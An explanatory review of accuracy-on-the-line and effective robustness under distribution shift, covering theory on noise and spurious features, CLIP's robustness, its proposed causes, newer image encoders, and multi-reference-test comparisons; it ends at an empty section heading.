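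Suppose two classifiers both have 90% ID accuracy. One relies on features with a noise variance of 0.01, the other on features with a noise variance of 1. A shift adds noise with a variance of 0.24 to every feature. The noise's standard deviation becomes five times as large for the first classifier but only 1.11 times as large for the second. Their accuracies therefore fall to about 60% and 88%, so no single line relating ID accuracy to accuracy under the shift can fit both.

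If the added noise instead has the same covariance as the data, so that it varies most where the data do, every classifier's standard deviation grows by the same factor and the accuracies fall on a line again. When Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10, matching the noise to the covariance of the images raised the R² of the linear fit from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance matters, but it doesn't explain why accuracies stayed on a line under simulated fog.

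An adversary who knows the classifier's weights can break the line with a much smaller shift. If the adversary chooses Δ to point directly against the weights, the last term in the Gaussian equation no longer averages out. In the settings of Miller and colleagues' simulation, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should score about 82% after a random shift. An adversarial Δ of length 0.03, about a thirtieth as long as the random one, would lower its accuracy to about 66%.

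### Wrong labels and nuisance features

The line can also slope downward, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen when models memorise wrong labels and the data contain many nuisance features, meaning features irrelevant to the task.

In their first experiment, networks classified handwritten digits by whether they were below five. The digits' colours were correlated with the labels, and the team changed some training labels at random. They trained each network until it fit every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested it on data with correct labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but the relationship became negative when more were wrong.

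They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images, using training data that linked geographic region to the label and applying label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fit the noisy training data perfectly, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The relationship was positive when the labels were clean. It was weaker but still positive when the labels were noisy and the networks had not memorised all of them, for example because training stopped early.

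The features relevant to the task can't account for a wrong label, so a model can fit it only by using other details of the example. This does little harm while those details are random, but a shift that moves many of them in an unfavourable direction can overturn the model's predictions.

Sanyal and colleagues' theorem describes a linear classifier under a shift that leaves the relevant features unchanged. It has three conditions:

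- The classifier uses k nuisance features, with weights between w_min and w_max in absolute size.
- On average, the shift pushes against the classifier. It lowers the classifier's score by at least g times the total size of the nuisance weights.
- No example that the classifier labels positive has a score above w_min · g · k.

If C is the highest such score and v measures the random variation in the shift, the probability that the shift turns a positive prediction negative is at least

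1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k (w_min · g − C/k)² / (2v² · w_max²).

For example, suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1 in size, with g = 0.5, v = 1 and C = 2. The guaranteed probability is 22% with 50 nuisance features in use and 99% with 100.

The theorem concerns the errors of one classifier. For the line to reverse across many classifiers, those with higher ID accuracy must also rely more on nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues produced this effect in a simulation with one relevant feature and 299 nuisance features by enlarging the training set. Because the rate of label noise was fixed, more data improved ID accuracy but also added wrong labels to memorise, and OOD accuracy fell. Collecting more data of the same quality can therefore reduce OOD accuracy.

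A shift is unlikely to push against the classifier by chance. In the Gaussian model, a random shift in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights, and in Sanyal and colleagues' simulation the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy became more positive as the shift approached that angle. A reversal of this relationship therefore requires some reason for the shift to oppose what the model has learned, such as a spurious correlation that the shift weakens or reverses. Both image experiments had a spurious correlation built in, and Sanyal and colleagues report evidence that the reversal depended on it.

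The satellite experiment used far more label noise than a carefully labelled dataset has, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. A result from Miller and colleagues suggests that the length of training can matter in practice too. On the breast-cancer slides, the R² between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.39 for fully trained models and 0.77 when training stopped at the point chosen on ID validation data. They did not establish why, and memorised details are only one possible cause.

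### Benchmarks with a strong line

If a harmful spurious correlation can break the line, a benchmark with a strong positive line may not contain one. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) used this point to criticize the field's standard benchmarks. Many methods try to stop models from using spurious correlations, yet ordinary training often achieves the highest OOD accuracy on popular benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks lacking the kind of shift those methods are meant to handle.

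Their theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When the conditions hold, accuracy-on-the-line disappears. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift doesn't test for this reliance. The argument assumes one can separate the features a model should use from those it should ignore.

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Sanmi Koyejo gives the example of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube.

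A small calculation with the Gaussian model shows how strong such a shift has to be. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cows from camels by adding a score for the animal's shape to w times a score for the background. In training, both scores average +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. After the shift, the background score averages r for cows and −r for camels. The probit of accuracy is then

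(1 + wr) / √(1 + w²).

| Weight on background (w) | ID accuracy (r = 1) | Background less informative (r = 0.5) | Background uninformative (r = 0) | Background reversed (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 87% | 81% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 86% | 76% | 50% |

When the background becomes less informative but still helps, both classifiers that use it do better than the one that ignores it. When the background becomes uninformative or its correlation with the label reverses, greater reliance on it raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. Only tests with these stronger shifts would show that the classifier that ignores the background is more robust.

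The example also suggests caution in interpreting a positive line. If all the models gave the background the same weight of 0.5 and differed only in how noisy their scores were, ID and OOD accuracy would rise together even with the background reversed, and the points would lie exactly on a line with a slope of one-third. A positive line is therefore better evidence that a benchmark lacks harmful spurious correlations when the tested models differ in how much they rely on spurious features.

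Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading OOD datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy-on-the-line. They recommend prioritizing datasets that don't, and they warn against averaging results across datasets because the average can hide the few informative ones. To build better tests, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change real-world correlations.

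A sceptic could object that a correlation that holds across many real settings isn't spurious. If cows stand on grass in nearly every place where people will use the classifier, the background is useful evidence, and a model that ignores it will make more mistakes. On this view, a benchmark with a strong line is a realistic test, and one built to break the line may prepare models for conditions that will never arise in use. Stanford HAI itself describes the conditions in a misspecified benchmark as an ideal setting for machine learning.

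The objection is sound where the benchmark resembles the conditions of use, but the chest-tube case shows its limits. The link between tubes and collapsed lungs could hold in every hospital's archive, so a model that relies on it would do well on a new hospital's archive. It would still fail on undiagnosed patients, who have no tube and need the diagnosis most. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on how people will use the model, so agreement among several datasets can't settle the question. A strong linear trend supports predictions about shifts like the one in the benchmark, but it is little evidence that a model avoids shortcuts that the benchmark leaves intact.

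### Implications for pretraining

The theory also helps explain why pretraining sometimes moves models off the line. The Gaussian theorem requires the classifier's weights to be independent of the direction of the shift. Pretraining on other data can break this independence, because that data may contain information about the shifted distribution.

Suppose that, in Miller and colleagues' simulation settings, pretraining tilts the weights towards Δ by a cosine of 0.03, about ten times the typical random value. This adds 0.47 to the probit of OOD accuracy. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy would score about 91% on the shifted data instead of 82%, and one with 70% would score 80% instead of 64%. If all pretrained models have the same tilt, they form a new line with a higher intercept and the same slope. If the more accurate models are tilted more, the slope also increases.

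Miller and colleagues simulated something similar by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. This raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. For each amount of extra data, the models roughly followed a separate line, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this once the training data contain information about Δ.

Recht and colleagues' model leads to a similar conclusion if difficulty depends on the data a classifier was trained on. Sketches are hard for a network trained only on photographs. Including sketches in pretraining lowers their average difficulty, which raises the intercept. It may also change how much their difficulty varies, which changes the slope.

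Pretraining should help only if the extra data are relevant to the shift, and Miller and colleagues' experiments with CLIP fit this expectation. CLIP deviated significantly from the usual line on CIFAR-10 but not on satellite images. The researchers suggested that the web images in CLIP's training data contain many more everyday objects than objects relevant to the satellite task.

In Mania and Sra's account, a pretrained model could also rise above the line because it makes different mistakes from earlier models, even if the shift is mild. They guessed that this was true of CLIP but left the analysis to future work. One could test this by measuring the share of images that CLIP gets right and a more accurate ImageNet model gets wrong. If CLIP's mistakes resemble those of earlier models, this share should be as small as it was among the 66 models in their study.

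## Why zero-shot CLIP models rose above the ImageNet line

Before 2021, the clearest exceptions to the ImageNetV2 line were networks trained on far more data than usual, and they were only about two points above it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) then introduced OpenAI's CLIP. The best zero-shot CLIP model was nearly six points above the ImageNetV2 line and much further above the line on other tests. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so later research has tried to identify which difference was responsible.

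### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into vectors of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained both from scratch on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms and took at most 20,000 pairs per term. The search terms included every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

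Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs. The model computes the cosine similarity between every image vector v and every text vector t in the batch. For image i, the loss is

−ln [ exp(cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ],

where the sum covers all the texts in the batch and τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss is small when the image is much more similar to its own text than to the other 32,767. A second loss compares each text with all the images in the same way, and training minimises the average of the two. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because it contrasts true pairs with false ones. CLIP only has to match captions to images, never to write them.

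To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a lion", and CLIP chooses the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. Crabbé and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a linear last layer to the image encoder, with the text vectors as its weights. A linear probe has the same form but learns its weights from ImageNet's labelled images, so comparing the two shows what training on ImageNet changes when the image encoder stays the same.

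### CLIP under natural shifts

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues had studied: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and two video datasets. Every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models. The gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift was up to 75% smaller, so a 40-point gap could shrink to 10.

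They then used ImageNet to train a linear probe on the best model's features. The table compares the zero-shot and linear-probe versions with EfficientNet-L2, one of the strongest earlier ImageNet models.

| Test | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, linear probe | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% | 74.7% |
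| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% | 84.9% |
| ObjectNet | 70.0% | 66.2% | 68.5% |

(Zero-shot CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes to choose from. For the 75% figure, Radford and colleagues avoided this problem by using ImageNet accuracy on the matching classes.)

The probe gained 9.2 points of accuracy on ImageNet, which Radford and colleagues equate to about three years of progress. Among the shifted tests, accuracy rose noticeably only on ImageNetV2, which was built to copy ImageNet. It fell on the other four tests in the table and did not change significantly on the video datasets.

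Radford and colleagues say that this adaptation removes almost all of CLIP's robustness benefit. That is nearly true on ImageNetV2, where zero-shot CLIP is 5.7 points above the line fitted by Recht and colleagues and the probe is only 1.3 points above it. On the average of the five shifted tests, however, zero-shot CLIP is about 38 points above the line fitted by Crabbé and colleagues, the probe about 25 and EfficientNet-L2 about 20. The discrepancy is probably because Radford and colleagues compared the probe with the best earlier ImageNet models, which were themselves well above the baseline. ImageNet-A also inflates the figures for the strongest models, because its trend bends upward.

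Radford and colleagues fitted probes with 1 to 128 labelled ImageNet images per class, and effective robustness fell as the number of images grew. With 16 images per class, the probe matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. A later section covers fine-tuning that also changes the encoder.

Some of CLIP's advantage comes from its flexible vocabulary. The YouTube video set has a broad "person" class that ImageNet lacks, so researchers testing an ImageNet classifier have to combine its predictions for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Using each test's own class names raised average effective robustness by five points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets. On the ordinary YouTube frames, zero-shot CLIP reached 95.2% this way, while the linear probe, limited to ImageNet's classes, scored 68.7%. This flexibility is useful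 in practice, but the gains from it don't show that CLIP's visual features are more robust.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed CLIP's robustness gain on natural distribution shifts. On the benchmark's other tests, CLIP generally did no better than the corresponding standard models.

### Five possible causes

Radford and colleagues suggested that a zero-shot model can't exploit patterns specific to ImageNet because it never trained on it. They added that the model can still exploit spurious correlations shared by its pretraining data and the test data. They also said the gain in robustness might instead come from the large, varied pretraining dataset or the use of language.

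Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. They left out the encoder's architecture because Radford and colleagues had already found that it made no difference.

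### Training-set size

Training on a random sample of a dataset changes the number of images but not the distribution they come from. Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had found that this change moves a model along its line, not off it. Fang and colleagues therefore ruled out dataset size as the cause of CLIP's effective robustness, although CLIP still needed a large dataset for its high ImageNet accuracy.

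Most of that evidence comes from datasets hundreds of times smaller than CLIP's. Crabbé and colleagues report accuracies for publicly available CLIP models, which allow a rough check at larger scale. The last two columns show the results of applying their fitted line to those accuracies.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | ImageNet | Five shifted tests | Line's prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
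| ResNet-50 | ImageNet pictures with titles, descriptions and tags | 28% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M (Flickr) | 32% | 18% | 11% | +7 |
| ResNet-50 | CC-12M (web images) | 36% | 27% | 13% | +14 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60% | 44% | 23% | +21 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M (web images) | 73% | 64% | 32% | +32 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B (web images) | 74% | 66% | 33% | +33 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp (web images) | 79% | 76% | 38% | +38 |

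LAION-2B has about five times as many image-text pairs as LAION-400M and comes from a similar source, but training on it added only about one point of effective robustness, while CC-12M produced twice as much effective robustness as YFCC-15M with fewer images. Models in the table that were trained on public data also have the gain, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI's private dataset.

### Captions and class labels on the same images

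To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they traced the images back to their web addresses and retrieved the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. The dataset, ImageNet-Captions, covers 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. For 94% of the captioned images, the text contains the class name.

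A ResNet-50 version of CLIP trained on the images and captions reached 31.5% on ImageNet, while the same image encoder with an ordinary classification layer, trained on the images and labels, reached 48.7%. Both followed roughly the same trends on most of the shifted tests, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models.

Two of the smaller models had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. The one trained with captions on 60% of the images scored 23.0%, and the one trained with labels on 20% of them scored 22.8%. Across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, the caption-trained model averaged 8.5% and the label-trained model averaged 8.3%. The caption-trained model was 2.2 points better on ObjectNet and slightly worse on the other three.

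Fewer than half a million captions may be too few for a text encoder to learn much about language, so Fang and colleagues also tried starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million pairs. With that encoder frozen, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not increase. The model averaged 15.6% on the same four shifted tests, almost exactly the value obtained by interpolating between models trained on labels with slightly lower and slightly higher ImageNet accuracy.

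Replacing the captions with a fixed sentence, "A photo of a" followed by the class name, raised ImageNet accuracy to 50.5% but again did not improve robustness. For this task, the extra words in the original captions seem to have mostly hindered training.

### The same images without a language model

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They removed almost all the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset for which CLIP models trained on it do rise above the ImageNet line.

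They began with an encoder trained on the images alone by SimCLR. This method teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair. To obtain labels, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the images whose captions matched exactly one class, about 1.7 million of the 15 million. They then fine-tuned the encoder on these images as an ordinary classifier.

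The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions with the same ViT-B/16 architecture, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness. The classifier's labels came from human-written text, but it had no text encoder and learned nothing else from the captions. Language supervision is therefore unnecessary for the gain on this dataset.

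### Prompts and the contrastive loss

Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred prompt variations on a trained CLIP model. They changed the templates, the class names and the number of synonyms, and in some runs put random words around the class name. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

For example, replacing half of a baseline model's answers with random guesses would cut its accuracy from 75% to about 37.5% on ImageNet and from 34% to 17% on the five shifted tests. That 17% is four points above the line's prediction of 13%.

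To test the role of the contrastive loss, Fang and colleagues examined models trained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which learn from images without captions. These had little or no effective robustness. Models trained with MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, were more robust than the others but much less so than CLIP, and the researchers could not explain why. So the training method may matter somewhat, even though the contrastive loss doesn't account for CLIP's gain.

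### Does the training distribution explain the gain?

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness. In their account, language matters indirectly, because captions let developers use a wide range of web images without paying anyone to label them consistently, and the variety of the images makes the model robust.

There is strong evidence that changing the training images changes effective robustness and that adding captions to ImageNet's images does not. The evidence that the variety of the images is the reason is weaker, because the experiments never varied it separately from other properties of the datasets. The experiments also tested most of the possible causes one at a time and on small datasets, so they don't rule out that language helps only when combined with a much larger and more varied dataset.

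The finding also doesn't settle how to interpret effective robustness when models were trained on different data. CLIP's training images from the web may include many that resemble the images in the shifted tests. The next section examines this possibility, along with comparisons that use more than one reference test.

### Mixing web datasets

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether variety is enough to make a model robust. If it is, combining several web datasets should produce a more robust model than any of them alone. They trained ResNet-50 CLIP models on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each of six sources: YFCC, LAION, CC-12M, Reddit posts, Shutterstock pictures and Wikipedia images.

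No training source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, and those trained on Reddit had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock led on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced nearly the same line. Careful curation did not guarantee robustness, since Wikipedia did not necessarily beat sources with minimal filtering.

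Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on a mix of 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION, and the resulting line lay between those of the two sources. The line stayed in almost the same place when they used all 30 million pairs, which is further evidence that dataset size doesn't determine its height. Changing the proportions of the mix moved the line smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

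Their theory helps explain these results. As in Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, a linear classifier separates two classes, but now the training data can differ from both tests. Let θ be the direction that separates the classes in the training data, and θ₁ and θ₂ the corresponding directions in the reference and shifted tests. With ρ₁ and ρ₂ measuring how cleanly the classes separate in each test, the slope on the probit scale is

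[ρ₂ · cos(θ₂, θ)] / [ρ₁ · cos(θ₁, θ)].

The number of training examples multiplies both probits by the same factor, so it cancels out of the slope. The slope still depends on the direction θ, so each training distribution can have its own line.

For example, suppose the two test directions are 60° apart and ρ₁ = ρ₂. A source aligned with the reference test has a slope of cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.5, and a source halfway between the tests has a slope of 1. If the class means are equally far apart in both sources, an equal mixture of the sources points 15° away from the reference direction and has a slope of cos 45° / cos 15° = 0.73. For models with 90% reference accuracy, these three slopes would give shifted accuracies of 74%, 90% and 83%.

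Averaging the outputs of two CLIP models trained on separate sources gave accuracies on nearly the same line as those of a single model trained on the mixture. A developer who already has a model for each source can therefore estimate how robust a model trained on the mixture would be without training it.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating each data source separately and using more data from the better ones, rather than sampling at random from all of them. That advice works best when the developer knows which shift to expect. When the shift is unknown, a mixture could be a sensible compromise, because its robustness on each test falls between that of the better source and that of the worse one.

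Nguyen and colleagues also considered whether filtering explained LAION's success. LAION's creators had used OpenAI's CLIP to discard web pairs whose image and text vectors had a similarity below 0.3. In Nguyen and colleagues' theoretical model, filtering data with a more robust model improves the slope of a model trained on that data, but not beyond the filtering model's own slope. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked whether OpenAI's CLIP had a better slope than a model trained on the unfiltered web data, so filtering remained only a possible explanation.

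The experiments used far fewer image-text pairs than OpenAI did, but Nguyen and colleagues expected the results to hold at larger scale. This was partly because the developers of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, had found that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer followed the same trend as OpenAI's models.

Radford and colleagues had already found that ordinary accuracy also depends on the content of the training data. They trained one model on YFCC and another on an equally large sample of CLIP's own data. Average zero-shot accuracy across their tests was almost the same, at 29.6% for the YFCC model and 30.0% for the other. But the YFCC model scored 48.6% on flower species, against 21.7% for the other model, and 3.8% on car models, against 10.9%. They suspected that Flickr users, whose photos make up YFCC, photograph a lot of flowers. Together with the results on mixtures,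 this suggests that the training data's relevance to the test matters more than its variety.

### Inside robust models

Crabbé and colleagues compared what robust and non-robust models had learned. They examined the last layer of 39 models, including 16 robust zero-shot CLIP encoders, and found that many of the robust ones had outlier features, which are components of the image vector that are far larger than the rest.

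They detected these with kurtosis. For an image vector with d components h₁ to h_d, mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

(1/d) · Σᵢ [(hᵢ − μ)/σ]⁴.

Gaussian components give a kurtosis of about 3. Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each component's deviation from the mean, so a few extreme components raise it sharply. In a vector of 512 components, one component ten standard deviations from the mean adds about 20. Many robust models had values far above 3, while the supervised ImageNet models and the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions stayed close to 3.

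Two other properties did not distinguish the robust models from the non-robust ones. Crabbé and colleagues found directions with an unusually strong influence on the classifier's output in the robust models, but also in the non-robust ImageNet-Captions models. They also counted how many of 1,197 visual concepts, such as objects, materials and textures, each model encoded. Zero-shot CLIP models encoded more than supervised models, but so did some of the non-robust models trained on captions. This suggests that training on captions leads a model to encode more concepts without necessarily making it more robust.

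The outlier features seem to accompany robustness rather than cause it. Crabbé and colleagues propose that both result from large and varied pretraining data. Their results for CoCa, another family of image-text models, support this view. Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced the kurtosis of the two models tested from 12.0 and 15.5 to 3.6 and 4.6, close to the Gaussian value. Their effective robustness fell from 24 and 34 points to 14 and 21, so more than half of it remained after the outliers had largely disappeared.

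The features could still be useful as a warning sign, because measuring kurtosis requires no data from the shifted distribution. Crabbé and colleagues suggest using them this way when the shift is unknown in advance. This use would first need testing beyond ImageNet, since all of their evidence comes from ImageNet and its variants.

### Newer encoders

Image encoders from 2025 are still far above the ImageNet line on average. *DINOv3* (2025) reports accuracies for two of them, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, each with a classifier trained on ImageNet on top of the frozen encoder. DINOv3 is self-supervised, so it learned from images without captions or class labels. SigLIP 2 learned from images and text, as CLIP did. EfficientNet-L2 is a useful comparison because its ImageNet accuracy is almost the same.

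| Test | EfficientNet-L2 | SigLIP 2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2% | 81.6% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.7% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6% | 71.8% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 84.9% | 84.6% | 86.9% |
| ObjectNet | 68.5% | 78.6% | 79.0% |

Crabbé and colleagues' line predicts an average of about 53% on the five shifted tests for SigLIP 2 and 51% for DINOv3. Both average about 82%, which is 29 and 31 points above the line. The linear probe on the original CLIP was about 25 points above it.

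These figures rely on extending the line beyond the models used to fit it, but comparing DINOv3 with EfficientNet-L2 avoids that problem. At nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, DINOv3 is 24 points better on sketches, 16 on ImageNet-R and about 10 on ObjectNet, but only one or two points better on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. The advantage is largest where images differ from ordinary photographs in style. DINOv3 loses 7.0 points on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues' line predicted a loss of 8.6 for EfficientNet-L2, so DINOv3 is close to the line on that test.

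DINOv3, an encoder trained without captions, matches one of the strongest image-text models on these tests. This also supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion about language, at much higher accuracy. However, the two models also differ in training data, size and method, so the evidence is less controlled than that from ImageNet-Captions.

The ObjectNet result also has a limitation. *Perception Encoder* (2025) notes that the standard version of the test uses only the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes that overlap with ImageNet, which rewards models for doing well on ImageNet's classes. The paper introduces a test built from the full set to measure recognition more generally.

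*CLIMP* (2026) replaces CLIP's transformer encoders with Mamba, a different type of sequence-processing network, and presents its results as direct evidence that architecture can matter more than the amount of data. The best Mamba version averaged 35.2% on five shifted tests, two points more than the best transformer tested. The largest difference was on ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the transformer remained ahead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The two-point gain could come entirely from higher ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't establish greater effective robustness. Testing the claim would require training both architectures on the same data at several sizes and checking whether their results fall on different lines.

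## Whether CLIP's gain survives a fairer comparison

Zero-shot CLIP's height above the ImageNet line could be misleading. ImageNet's test set resembles the baseline models' training data but not CLIP's, so it may understate CLIP's accuracy on images like its own training data. Researchers also designed the shifted tests to differ from ImageNet rather than from web images, so CLIP may have trained on many similar images.

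### Changing the reference test

Zhouxing Shi and colleagues tested the first possibility in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models' line was above the ImageNet models' line except at very low accuracies, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding. When they plotted it against accuracy on a YFCC test instead, the order mostly reversed and the ImageNet models appeared more robust.

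A model tends to score lower on a reference test that doesn't match its training data. The line then predicts a low OOD accuracy for it, which the model can exceed without doing unusually well on the shifted test.

YFCC and LAION have no class labels, so the team labeled images by matching their text to ImageNet class names, much as Fang and colleagues had. They used tags for YFCC and full captions for LAION. For each class with at least 100 matching images, they set aside 50 for testing and excluded them from training. This produced a YFCC test of 22,550 images in 451 classes and a LAION test of 20,400 images in 408 classes. People often tag photos with things that aren't visible in them, so some of these labels are probably wrong.

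### From a line to a plane

Shi's team then used both reference tests in the same calculation, which they call multi-ID effective robustness. If a model has accuracy x on one reference test and y on the other, the baseline prediction is

β(x, y) = σ(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b).

The baseline is now a plane in three dimensions, with weights w₁ and w₂ and intercept b. The fit and the final subtraction work as before.

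A made-up example shows how a plane can resolve the contradiction:

| Model | ImageNet test | Web test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 70% | 50% | 36% |
| Trained on web images | 50% | 70% | 36% |

Suppose a web-trained model and an ImageNet-trained model both score 36% on the shifted test, and each scores 50% on the other's original test. If the line for ImageNet-trained models predicts 19% on the shifted test from a 50% score on ImageNet, the web-trained model appears to have 17 points of effective robustness. If the line for web-trained models also predicts 19% from a 50% score on the web test, the ImageNet-trained model appears to have 17 points by that measure. A plane with w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −1 predicts 36% for both models, so neither has any effective robustness.

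Fitting such a plane to real models requires many different combinations of the two accuracies, so the team trained models on samples of 5% to 50% of each dataset and on mixtures of two datasets. The comparison of ImageNet with LAION used 107 models, and its CLIP models were trained on a random sample of 15 million LAION pairs. The team left out ImageNet-A because its trend is not linear.

### Results with two reference tests

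The table shows how the results changed when Shi and colleagues used the LAION test alongside ImageNet. The last two columns give the average effective robustness, in points, of the models trained only on LAION.

| Shifted test | R², ImageNet only | R², both tests | LAION models, ImageNet only | LAION models, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
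| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 |

The LAION models' effective robustness, averaged over the four tests, fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. In a separate comparison, the YFCC models' effective robustness fell from 2.59 points to 0.77.

The single-test figures come from one line fitted to all 107 models, so the ImageNet models were below it by 5.05 points on average. The original gap between the two groups was about 11 points, and fitting a plane removed nearly all of it.

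Effective robustness also fell on CIFAR-10's replications, where Miller and colleagues had found ImageNet models above the usual line. On CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet models had 3.91 points of effective robustness with CIFAR-10 as the only reference test and 0.56 with both reference tests.

Adding a predictor cannot lower R² on the data used for the fit, so some improvement was guaranteed. A more serious objection is that the two scores together indicate which data a model was trained on, because ImageNet models do relatively better on the ImageNet test and LAION models on the LAION test. The plane could then correct for each group's average without capturing anything general about robustness.

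The models trained on mixtures provide a partial check. When the team left them out of the fit, the average prediction error for these models rose only from 1.19 to 1.56 points on ImageNet-R, but nearly doubled on ObjectNet, from 1.47 to 2.91. The plane therefore generalizes to models between the two groups, but less well on ObjectNet.

### Models from other groups

The team also tested models that other researchers had trained and that were not used in the fit. For OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, adding the LAION test lowered average effective robustness from 22.59 points to 1.30. It fell from 38.92 to −1.31 on ImageNet-Sketch and from 39.80 to 7.49 on ImageNet-R.

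The 7.49 points could be a real gain that the two reference tests don't explain. They could also come from extrapolation, since the CLIP models used to fit the plane were trained on at most about 15 million LAION pairs, whereas OpenCLIP was trained on about 400 million. The original 39.80 is no more reliable, because a line with an R² of 0.216 predicts little.

Two other kinds of model kept part of their gain. SLIP, which combines CLIP's training with self-supervised learning on images, was on average 3.19 points above the plane after training on YFCC. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning, had a mean gain of 4.68 points with LAION pretraining. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from either result, because both methods may change what counts as the model's training distribution.

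The method's main limitation is that it requires knowing the training data. OpenAI never released CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, so nobody can build a matching reference test for the original CLIP models. Comparing more than two training datasets would require more reference tests and more trained models. The method also assumes that the reference tests resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted test.

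The two measures can rank models differently even when the models were trained on the same data. The team compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. For the LAION models on ImageNetV2, τ was −0.49 between the ranking based on the LAION test alone and the one based on both tests. For models with the same training data, the team recommends using the ordinary measure and supplementing it with the new one.

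### Artefact or advantage?

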